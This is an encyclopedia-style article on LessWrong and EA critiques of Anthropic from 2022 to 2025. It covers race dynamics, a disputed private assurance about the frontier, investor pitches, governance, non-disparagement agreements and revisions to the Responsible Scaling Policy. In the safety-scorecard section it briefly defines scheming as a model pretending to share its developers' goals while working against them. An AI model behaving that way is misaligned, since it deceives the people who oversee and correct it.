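# LessWrong and Effective Altruism Critiques of Anthropic's Strategy, 2022–2025

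## Why did safety-minded people back Anthropic, and why did others say it would speed up the race?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for its Claude language models. Former researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded it in early 2021. They argued that safety research needed access to the most capable models, and that a company that prioritized safety should be among those building them. Many of its early funders and recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide where their money and careers will do the most good. Others came from LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning whose users worried about AI long before ChatGPT. The two groups overlap heavily, and writers often post the same essay on both LessWrong and the EA Forum.

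Many of Anthropic's critics came from the same communities as its backers. Between 2022 and 2025 they charged that the company was speeding up the AI race, had broken a private assurance about how far it would push AI capabilities, had weakened its own safety policy, and had lobbied in ways that contradicted its public position. The charge about the race is the oldest, and the others depend on it, because nobody would have needed promises of restraint if building ever more powerful models did no harm.

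In this debate, the "frontier" means the most capable AI models available at a given time, and a company pushes it by building or releasing a more capable one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023, links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company must have in place.

### The case for large models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the founders' reasoning. They conceded that experimental safety research does not inherently require large models, but thought that at the time it did. In their view, some of the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how a safety method changes as models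 grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

The founders wrote that they must avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", but they also feared that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. Their main example was Claude. The company trained a first version in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, by which time OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

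On LessWrong, in the thread under Anthropic's summary of these views, several people gave the company credit for this because it had passed up investment and publicity that most start-ups would have taken. One commenter ranked the options from best to worst: build nothing, build in secret, build something competitors hear about, show it off, release it. Another doubted that Anthropic had kept Claude secret. This person wrote that word of it had reached OpenAI staff, and gave about a 30 percent chance that a demo had prompted much of the work on ChatGPT.

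*What just happened?*, a later history of the field by a researcher who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, instead traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that browsed the internet, and to techniques from InstructGPT, another OpenAI model. If that is right, OpenAI did not need Claude to learn how to build a chatbot. Neither account rules out the possibility that news of Claude hurried the launch.

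Commenters in the thread disagreed more sharply about how to act without knowing how hard AI safety would be. Anthropic had divided possible futures into optimistic scenarios, where existing safety methods are nearly enough; intermediate ones; and pessimistic ones, where nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In a pessimistic scenario, the company's job would be to prove the danger and warn others. A staff member said views inside the company averaged out to a roughly even spread across these scenarios. A critic replied that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario was a large risk to accelerate towards.

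Another critic cited Anthropic's own evidence that abilities appear suddenly. In one Anthropic paper, a slight increase in model size raised the success rate at three-digit addition from almost zero to about 80 percent. Anthropic treated such surprises as a reason to study larger models. The critic thought they were a reason to stop at the current size and work out what had happened between GPT-3 and GPT-4, since a company that cannot explain its current models gives little reason for confidence about the next ones. This disagreement is close to the crux of the whole dispute, and more evidence of sudden jumps does not settle it, because each side thinks the jumps support its position.

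### Early money and early doubts

Anthropic raised $124 million in a Series A round in 2021 and $580 million in a Series B in April 2022, when it had around 40 staff. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major EA donor, invested in the Series A. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of EA's most visible donors, led the Series B, and about $500 million of it came from him and his companies.

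When FTX collapsed in November 2022, EA Forum users asked who would end up controlling Anthropic. The answers suggested that FTX's stake would not give anyone control. One user, working from a press report that valued the company at $4 billion, estimated that all the Series B investors together held about 14 percent. Tallinn later wrote that the FTX shares carried no votes.

The EA movement's good reputation could also help Anthropic. One commenter on an anonymous EA Forum appeal, *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, disliked the post but thought somebody should write a better one. The commenter observed that newcomers to AI safety felt well disposed to Anthropic by default because of its EA connections.

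That closeness had already bothered people in 2022. In an August essay (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander asked his audience to imagine Exxon and Greenpeace as two wings of a single "fossil fuel community", going to the same parties. He also gave reasons for leaving things as they were. According to Katja Grace's summary that December in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, he worried that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so that reckless ones would reach advanced AI first.

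The plainest objection that year to Anthropic developing AI at all came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long pessimistic about AI. In December 2022, Rob Bensinger's *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* set out the views of his colleague Nate Soares. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system roughly as able as a person across all kinds of tasks.) Soares wanted Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the rest to pause capabilities work, which is research that makes models more powerful, and thought any one of them could do good by pausing alone.

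Soares distinguished safety research that goes faster when more people join in from research that has to proceed one insight after another and is therefore limited by calendar time. He believed that better models helped mainly with the first kind and left less time for the second. He also thought the field already had plenty to study, since understanding lagged far behind existing systems. He rated Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI and DeepMind, partly because it published less, but thought this advantage came nowhere near outweighing the harm of adding another developer.

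People who took the danger seriously never agreed on this. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collected answers from 11 experts on whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities. One thought the considerations on both sides had similar weight, and another thought nobody had any plan for surviving AGI.

### How a release could speed up rivals

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and presented it as leading the field, the usual complaint was that the release was "bad for race dynamics", meaning that one company's progress leads rivals to move faster or spend less on safety. An EA Forum analysis that month, also posted to LessWrong, made the charge easier to assess by asking what exactly OpenAI would do differently.

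Suppose OpenAI releases its next model three months early. It would have to save that time in one or more of the four stages the author listed: the main training run, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, testing for dangerous abilities, and product development with user trials. OpenAI needs to beat Claude 3, so it is unlikely to shorten training and would have to cut safety testing or product work instead.

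Cutting product work does not necessarily make anyone less safe, and cutting safety testing matters only if the model is dangerous and the missing tests would have caught the danger. The author did not expect the next model, GPT-5, to be that dangerous, but saw a risk that a company that got away with thin testing once might repeat it with a model that was. A bad release could also lead to more testing, if it alarmed the public as Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, "Sydney", did in 2023 and embarrassed OpenAI.

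A rival might instead move money and people from alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, to capabilities. The author doubted that OpenAI could convert existing alignment teams, whose skills and motives differ, and added that outsiders would have heard if it had tried. But with a larger lead, OpenAI might have given more of its future hires and computing power to safety. This seems the stronger form of the worry, though it is nearly impossible to check because it depends on what OpenAI would have done in other circumstances. OpenAI did dissolve its "superalignment" team two months later, in May 2024. That weakens the author's case that such teams were secure, but the timing is not evidence that Claude 3 was the cause.

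The remaining mechanism is leakage, in which competitors learn from a published result that an approach can work, even when the company keeps its method secret. OpenAI once announced that its models could insert text into the middle of a passage, which was puzzling because they generate words only from left to right. An outsider soon guessed that OpenAI had moved the middle of each training document to the end, which teaches the model to fill gaps. For Claude 3, the author put the worst case at three months' acceleration and thought even that was unlikely, because Google had already published comparable results for Gemini Ultra.

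The March analysis weighed all this against the good that Anthropic does by staying near the front, where it sets norms. It argued that OpenAI would probably not have written anything like an RSP without Anthropic's example, though it allowed that the evaluation group METR may deserve the credit. Critics of the RSP agree that Anthropic influenced its rivals, but they think the result was bad. They say its policy staff promoted such policies to the British government, which asked the leading companies for theirs before its 2023 AI summit, and that a weak voluntary standard spread through the industry as a result. The two sides disagree about whether the safety work Anthropic popularized is any good, and the March analysis acknowledged that if it is not, Anthropic's leadership creates a false sense of security.

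Being near the front also brings in money, which the author expected Anthropic to spend partly on more testing and alignment research. Some of that money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, but only if funding for AI is limited. If investors will back every credible laboratory, a second strong company increases total spending and takes little from the first.

### The "moderate accelerationists"

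In a long 2025 LessWrong post, one critic argued that the researchers around Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had behaved as "moderate accelerationists" since their years at OpenAI, where they scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that founding a competitor made things worse. The critic guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. Google had the underlying technology but was slow to use it.

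Anthropic itself says that members of its founding team developed the scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably with size and data, and then led the training of GPT-3. *What just happened?* argues that Amodei's racing for OpenAI helped create the problem that he now offers to solve by racing for Anthropic. It also treats one of the company's first papers as a warning sign, because the paper described building a general language assistant as tackling alignment "directly", when the assistant had to be invented before there was anything to align. This record is weighty evidence about the founders' judgement, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's effect, because GPT-3 existed before the company did.

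An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 answered that the post was one-sided and wrong on many facts, and that he would have quit years earlier if he had believed it. He gave few details. Another commenter argued that if everyone who fears AI refuses to work on capabilities, the main effect is that the work goes to people who care less about the danger, and any slowdown is a smaller effect.

Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic, replied that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money and that without him the company would probably have taken venture capital from the start. His policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he thought his philanthropy would be needed more if AI moved fast. He accepted that investing signals approval, which had made him hesitate at the time, and that "aligned" investors may have helped the company recruit. Still, it was not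 obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined. Wei Dai, a veteran LessWrong writer, had turned down a chance to invest because he did not want to endorse Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or become biased in the company's favour.

Tallinn is probably right that other investors would have supplied the money if he hadn't. But if capital was that plentiful, Anthropic can hardly have left OpenAI with much less of it, which weakens another defence of the company. The AI safety company Conjecture criticised this kind of reasoning in general in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10 percent should demand far stronger evidence than people usually do before speeding up AI development.

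Nobody has supplied evidence that meets that standard. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a MIRI series, Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) complained that Anthropic had never published a numerical estimate comparing the risk it causes with the risk it removes. They suspected that an honest estimate would look unacceptable, which gave the company a reason not to make one. They anticipated the objection that any such figure would be a guess, and answered that NASA publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and that critics can only correct a number they can see.

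The demand is fair, since the case for Anthropic has always been a claim about net effects. The critics' own figures, "three months at worst" for Claude 3 and "a few years" for OpenAI, are no firmer, because they are forum writers' guesses about different events.

### Who can restrain the company

The founding argument also assumed that Anthropic's leaders would stay free to put safety first as costs grew. From 2023, Anthropic raised money well beyond the EA world, and its pitch to investors alarmed many forum users. Amazon became a major backer, and critics later alleged that Amazon's interests had shaped Anthropic's lobbying.

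In 2025 a journalist obtained a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He expected accusations of hypocrisy because he had written that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. He acknowledged that investors who might join future rounds gain "some soft power", which makes their later demands harder to resist. He planned to take what money he could get without conditions and to resist any conditions that came later. Critics thought the memo described the problem but did not adequately solve it.

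Anthropic's formal protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. The Trust appoints some of Anthropic's directors and was meant to eventually choose a majority. Forum critics doubted its power in practice. They said it was slow to use its rights and that its choices included Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, both of whom Anthropic praised for their experience in scaling technology companies. Part of the agreement with investors is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Trust's directors could dismiss Amodei.

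The employee who had answered the 2025 post replied that there was no deadline for appointments, that all five board seats and four of a possible five trustee positions were filled, and that it was reasonable to spend a few months finding the right person. He was describing legal powers, but the critics were asking whether the trustees would ever use them against management, which appointments alone cannot show.

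A late 2025 post on the EA Forum drew these complaints together and concluded that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. Its author granted that other frontier companies behave worse, but he was persuaded by the direction of Anthropic's reversals. He argued that leaders who were honestly learning would sometimes revise towards more restraint and sometimes towards less, whereas Anthropic's kept moving towards less. He urged Anthropic's staff to demand stronger governance or stop working on capabilities.

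Even if he is right about the pattern, the leaders could have acted in good faith. Competition pushes every company the same way, and sincere people under steady pressure would produce a similar record. But this explanation somewhat weakens the founding argument, which relied on the leaders being able to withstand that pressure.

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (Associated Press, November 2026) reported a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The company's first two funding rounds together had raised $704 million, less than a hundredth of that. Early backers who kept their shares and meant to spend the gains on AI safety can now do so on a scale that few of them could have planned for in 2021. Anthropic also now has many shareholders who did not invest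 with that aim.

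## Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

On March 4, 2024, Anthropic released three Claude 3 models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, of which Opus was the largest. In the launch announcement, excerpted in AIwire (2024), the company wrote that Opus beat its peers on most common benchmarks and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". It also described being at the frontier as the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes, and promised frequent updates over the next few months.

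Many people on LessWrong thought Anthropic had given a private assurance that its releases would not meaningfully advance the frontier. Nobody has produced a written version. One blogger who covered the launch remembered hearing about the assurance many times but could not find a source.

The argument that followed mixed up three questions: whether Anthropic made a promise, whether Claude 3 broke it, and whether the company let a useful misunderstanding stand. A company could benefit from a rumour that it had made a promise even if it hadn't, or it could make a vague promise and keep to the letter of it. Whether the release did any harm is a separate question, and most respondents to a LessWrong poll doubted that it did.

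### Was there a promise?

People most often cite Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors, as a witness. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an EA Forum post about a later model, Dario Amodei gave him the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's own statement was later taken down, but a LessWrong commenter wrote in 2025 that they had read it before it was removed. His testimony is strong evidence because he was a major backer and heard this from the chief executive, but it is his impression of a conversation, and Amodei's actual words are not public.

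Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has written about AI scaling for years, gave a fuller account after seeing that Moskovitz had spoken. He had discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and almost a year before the RSP. He understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only second-best models to the public. It would wait for somebody else to raise the standard and then catch up, which would let it stay relevant without feeding a race. Gwern thought the first two versions of Claude fitted this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

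Gwern's first-hand account is the most detailed anyone has given. However, Gwern wrote it more than 16 months after the conversation and after reading Moskovitz's version, so the two accounts are less independent than they look. They also differ on whether Anthropic could take a small lead, which a promise never to advance the frontier "meaningfully" would allow but a promise to release only second-best models would not.

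Much later, Mikhail Samin, who wrote the late 2025 EA Forum post calling Anthropic untrustworthy, reported that a third person, former FTX executive Nishad Singh, had come away with the same impression as Moskovitz. Samin added that Anthropic's leaders had made the promise to many people, including prospective employees, and that some of these people now felt Amodei had broken it. Singh's account would matter because FTX was a large investor in Anthropic, but it is the weakest of the three because it comes secondhand from a severe critic of the company.

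Amodei's public remarks were softer. On a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, he said that Anthropic should not race ahead, build models far bigger than other organizations' or stir up hype about the latest advances. He said it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". The critic who collected his podcast remarks after the Claude 3 launch conceded that none of them ruled out pushing the frontier, but thought they strongly suggested that Anthropic meant to stay slightly behind it. A defender thought the same remarks were compatible with matching GPT-4 a year after its release, and concluded that the community had engaged in wishful thinking.

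There was even less evidence of a promise in writing. Anthropic had said in a blog post that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and the post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic's Zac Hatfield-Dodds as saying that the company wanted to avoid "making things worse". *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says this was definitely Anthropic's "vibe" around 2022, but grants that it was never a hard public commitment.

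One LessWrong commenter, who admitted to more sympathy for Anthropic than most, distinguished between stating a current intention, making a commitment that extreme events might override, and taking a solemn vow, and said listeners often cannot tell which they have heard. The commenter thought LessWrong users tended to mistake statements of intention for vows. A critic replied that Moskovitz and Gwern are very different people, and that it would be strange for so many people to get the same misunderstanding from several Anthropic staff over several years, always in the company's favour.

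The evidence supports something between these positions. Amodei very probably described a real intention to at least two people, firmly enough that both took it for policy. It is unclear from the testimony whether he also said that Anthropic would stick to it if the market changed, as it did a month after Gwern's conversation.

### What Anthropic told investors

In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained some of Anthropic's fundraising documents. According to VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, industrial capture is nigh*, the documents described a plan to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. In the pitch deck, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

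Some critics concluded that if Amodei told investors he hoped for an insurmountable lead and told Moskovitz he would avoid any meaningful lead, he had lied to one of them. A defender suggested that start-ups routinely oversell themselves to venture capitalists. One critic replied that this went far beyond that and perhaps amounted to fraud.

Gwern did not see a contradiction, because a company can be too far ahead to catch without releasing its best model. If two companies hold first and second place, a third would have to spend perhaps $10 billion to train a competing model, knowing that the leaders could respond by cutting prices or releasing an improvement they had held back. Nobody would then have a reason to buy the third-place model, so the third company never enters the market. Gwern compared this to Intel and AMD, which earned large margins for years because challengers feared what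 they had in reserve. On this view, Anthropic could stay in second place permanently, make plenty of money and keep its promise.

One critic found it hard to believe that investors would give billions to a company that had promised never to sell a product clearly better than its main competitor's. The critic assumed that "anyone" in the deck included OpenAI. A reply pointed out that investors had accepted stranger terms, and described a start-up that raised tens of billions while asking investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", which is OpenAI's own wording.

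Gwern's argument is logically valid, and the deck's wording gives it a little support because Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural and of training models, not releasing them. The deck therefore does not prove that Amodei lied, but it does show that by spring 2023 Anthropic was raising money on the prospect of a decisive lead over most of the industry. It would have surprised anyone who took the frontier assurance to mean that the company was staying out of the race.

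### Did Claude 3 break it?

Simon Willison (2024), a programmer, called the release of Claude 3 "a really big deal" in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since OpenAI released it. He relied on Anthropic's own scores, which compared Claude 3 with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, not with GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger version OpenAI released that November.

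A LessWrong user compiled the published scores by model version and found that the November GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark where both had a score. Anthropic had partly acknowledged this in a footnote, noting that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo after optimizing their prompts. That tuning may have somewhat inflated GPT-4 Turbo's scores. Opus probably did better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Nobody had yet published a GPT-4 Turbo score for it, but Opus led the older GPT-4 by so much that the compiler expected it to beat GPT-4 Turbo too. Opus answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 65 to 75 percent for people with doctorates answering in their own field.

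Outside tests gave similar results. One commenter ran 267 of the New York Times's *Connections* word puzzles through a range of models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3 and the third-placed model, Mistral Large, 17.7. Opus also cost more than GPT-4 Turbo. Willison listed Opus at $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $75 per million of output, and GPT-4 Turbo at $10 and $30.

Using Claude 3 led one commenter to revise their view that it "does not substantially advance" the frontier. After a full day of using it in place of GPT-4, they found it noticeably better at coding and mathematical reasoning and concluded that it advanced the frontier at least a little. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile of the company, described Claude 3 as by some measures the most capable public system of its day.

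Whether this was a breach therefore depends on whose version of the assurance one uses. Under Moskovitz's version, Anthropic can argue that it kept its word, since a model roughly level with a four-month-old competitor is not much of an advance. Gwern's version is harder to satisfy, because Opus was at least a contender for best model in the world and Anthropic was marketing it as such.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Anthropic's marketing mattered more than Opus's benchmark scores. He came to think that Opus had meaningfully advanced the frontier, but said that others might disagree. He thought it was clear that the marketing contradicted what Anthropic had told people, and that the company kept advertising its model as the smartest on the market after the argument had broken out. He argued that if outsiders are ever to enforce a commitment like this, they have to act at the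 latest when the company publicly claims to have done the opposite.

Another participant was inclined to ignore marketing, saying that leaders and technical staff often disagree with it. Habryka replied that if a company's public statements don't count as evidence, it can get out of almost any commitment. Habryka's argument is stronger. Either Opus led the field and Anthropic had done what some of its supporters thought it never would, or Anthropic exaggerated in its announcement.

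### Did Anthropic let a misunderstanding stand?

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, gave the fullest reply from inside the company. He joined in 2023, after Gwern's conversation with Amodei. In March 2024 he wrote that when he was trying to understand Anthropic's strategy before joining, he never got the impression that it would not advance the state of the art. He had heard something vaguer, that Anthropic would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. He added that by 2024 the RSP had made the strategy more explicit.

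Hubinger said more that spring in the thread under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the release. He said he had been closely involved in the AI safety community since before Anthropic existed and had talked regularly to its senior staff, but had basically never heard of the assurance before Claude 3 came out. He remembered one exception, when someone outside Anthropic, who had heard it from another outsider, asked whether he had heard it too, and he said no. He accepted that the rumour existed, attributed it to "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone", and was not particularly concerned.

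Another commenter then reported that an Anthropic employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022, and privately sent Hubinger the employee's words. Hubinger replied that the words were nothing new to him and that the commenter had described them inaccurately. He wrote that people at Anthropic certainly used to talk about timing releases carefully, but that it had always been extremely clear to him that these were general thoughts about strategy, not commitments.

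Habryka wanted to know whether Hubinger had asked Anthropic's leaders what they had promised and to whom. He had already urged Hubinger in private to get confirmation, but Hubinger had not been interested at the time. After speaking to more people, Habryka said he would take "pretty strong bets" against the miscommunication story. He believed that Anthropic had made an explicit commitment to many people, in much the same words each time, and that several of its staff no longer felt bound by it.

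Hubinger is a good witness to what staff commonly said, but he had no particular reason to hear what Amodei told an investor in private. A game of telephone could explain how the rumour spread, but not how Moskovitz and Gwern came to believe it, since both got their understanding from Amodei himself. A weakness in Habryka's case is that most of his witnesses are anonymous, so nobody else can question them.

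In 2025 a LessWrong commenter set out six ways to read the testimony. Moskovitz and Gwern may have read too much into what Amodei said, and a reasonable bystander would blame them for the misunderstanding. Amodei may have communicated poorly, which was understandable but predictably confusing. He may have meant it and then changed his mind, which would mean that he broke a commitment and that the later denials were close to lies. He may have chosen open-ended words to reassure an important backer without binding himself. He may have lied to both men. Or he may have been confusing himself.

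The commenter argued that even poor communication is serious when someone is raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology, and that on any of the last four readings people should trust Amodei's other reassurances less. That conclusion doesn't require judging his character. The public evidence counts somewhat against the reading that the listeners were at fault, because there were two of them, and it fits a change of mind rather well. Anthropic employees told the same commenter at a social event that there had never been an explicit commitment, only "our de facto strategic priorities at the time". But distinguishing a change of mind from careful ambiguity depends on knowing Amodei's intentions, and there is little evidence about them.

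Anthropic benefited from its reputation for restraint. Perrigo reported that many in AI safety gave Amodei more credit than other chief executives because he had held back Claude in 2022, at a likely cost of billions of dollars. People had good reason to be impressed by that decision, which also made the frontier assurance easy to believe. One participant in the *Anthropic AI made the right call* thread thought nobody should have believed it, since practically no commercial organization of more than three or four people could keep such a promise. Another had also expected Anthropic to break it, but recalled that the company began before the ChatGPT boom, when a full-blown race between companies did not yet look inevitable.

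A commenter in the same thread distinguished outright lying from two milder possibilities. Staff might have known about the misconception and left it alone because it suited the company, or they might never have realized how many people held it. The second possibility is plausible before March 2024, and Hubinger's testimony supports it. It is much less plausible afterwards, because Anthropic employees were taking part in the argument. Yet the post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* still complained in June 2024 that the company had not clarified its commitments, and Samin was asking for an explanation more than a year later.

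In the LessWrong thread about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commenter reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic reportedly said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. This is one person's summary of a private exchange, and it concerns the policy in 2024, not what Amodei said in 2022. If it is accurate, it undercuts the defenders who had cited benchmarks to argue that Claude 3 was no real advance.

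Some people thought the hostile reception excused the company's silence. Critics had even written songs about the line in the blog post, and a firm treated this way for its candour will publish less. One critic replied that Anthropic could have removed most of the grievance with a short statement saying that it had not meant to make a binding commitment and that in future people should rely only on promises it put in writing. Such a statement would have been easy to make, so it is fair to hold the silence against Anthropic, whatever Amodei originally said. The silence also led one commenter who had been sharing ideas with the company to say they would probably stop for a while.

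### Later models

Later releases made the argument about Claude 3's benchmarks seem outdated. TIME (2024) described Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, as Anthropic's "latest broadside" in the race with OpenAI. On Anthropic's internal test of fixing and extending real software, the new model solved 64 percent of problems, compared with 38 percent for Claude 3 Opus.

In 2026 Anthropic did hold back a leading model, Mythos, for a time. A draft announcement that leaked in March and was reviewed by Fortune (2026) described a cautious rollout, starting with a small group of early users, because hackers might misuse the model. In late May, Fortune (2026) reported that only selected users had access, so that they could find and patch weaknesses in their own software, and that Anthropic would not release the model more widely until it had better safeguards. From the outside, this resembled the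 policy Gwern had described, in which Anthropic builds the best model and keeps it from the public. But Anthropic was waiting for its own safeguards to be ready, whereas under the frontier assurance it would have been waiting for a competitor to catch up.

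## Has Anthropic kept to its Responsible Scaling Policy?

Unlike the frontier assurance, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a public document, so anyone can compare its versions. Critics who did this found few clear breaches of the version in force at the time, but many changes to the policy itself, the most disputed of which gave the company more freedom.

### How the 2023 policy worked

The first version of the policy, dated September 19, 2023, made if-then commitments. If a model reached a specified capability, Anthropic would have specified safeguards in place or delay its work. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covers systems such as chess programs, and Anthropic kept all its Claude models at ASL-2 until May 2025. ASL-3 required better protection against misuse and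 against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One trigger for ASL-3 was a model's ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. If its ability to build models outpaced its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause, but later versions of the policy dropped this promise.

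Anthropic could amend the policy, but its board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish them before they took effect. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental and reserved any "substantial loosening" for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was near. Nobody outside Anthropic could veto a change or punish a breach.

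### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the closest readers of such policies, ran the website AI Lab Watch, which scored seven companies on what they were doing to prevent an AI catastrophe. In July 2025 Anthropic came first with 27 percent, followed by Google DeepMind with 21 percent and OpenAI with 17 percent. None of the other four scored above 5 percent.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI |
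|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |

Anthropic earned about 21 of its 27 points for risk assessment and safety research. It scored poorly on scheming, where a model pretends to share its developers' goals while working against them, and on protecting its model weights from the most capable attackers. DeepMind scored slightly higher on both.

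Stein-Perlman launched this version of the scorecard in May with the post *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025). He wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Anthropic's Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why, then, there were so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed a lot and were much better than nothing. Since the weights and scores were largely his own judgement, the six-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind means little, but the gap between those two and Meta, which scored 5 percent, is harder to dismiss. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, five months before the largest change to Anthropic's policy.

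### The non-disparagement agreements

Outsiders depend on current and former staff to report when a company breaks its own safety rules. In mid-2024, soon after news broke that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticize it, Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had used similar agreements with some of its staff. He said he was relying on private information, and that the agreements also barred people from revealing that they had signed.

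Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who was then in charge of carrying out the RSP, replied in July. He said Anthropic had never made anyone's vested shares depend on silence, as OpenAI had, but had put standard non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. He said the company had concluded that this conflicted with its mission and was removing the terms. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could disclose them.

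Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who had moved to DeepMind, disputed that last point. He said his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence or its terms. He also asked why Anthropic was making an exception only for safety if it now thought such agreements were wrong. Anthropic released him from his agreement entirely. McCandlish's reply fixed most of the practical problem, but by Nanda's account it understated what Anthropic had asked people to sign.

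That October Anthropic committed in the RSP not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from "publicly raising safety concerns", and to let signers disclose any non-disparagement terms it did use. Stein-Perlman liked having this in writing but wished Anthropic would give up non-disparagement agreements altogether. A former employee with a complaint about the company's lobbying, for example, might still have to work out whether it counts as a safety concern.

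### The October 2024 rewrite

Version 2.0 of the policy changed the testing schedule. The 2023 version had promised an evaluation "every 3 months". Under version 2.0, Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed since the last full assessment or effective compute had grown fourfold, and run another if either was true.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the new policy as the result of a year's experience, and admitted that the company had not always followed the old one to the letter. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in some tests had left out standard techniques for getting a model's best performance. In a longer account on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) added that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin the policy called for. It judged the risk from all these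 lapses to be minimal. It also said that the three-month testing schedule had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests.

Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) accepted a six-month interval between assessments for the time being but objected to the word "routinely", since a company that checks only every two months whether an assessment is due could let eight months pass. He was more worried by how much the new text left to the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. He thought that the policy should pass the "LeCun test" but that it failed. To pass, a policy must keep people safe even when carried out by someone who shares the views of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who doubts that AI threatens humanity.

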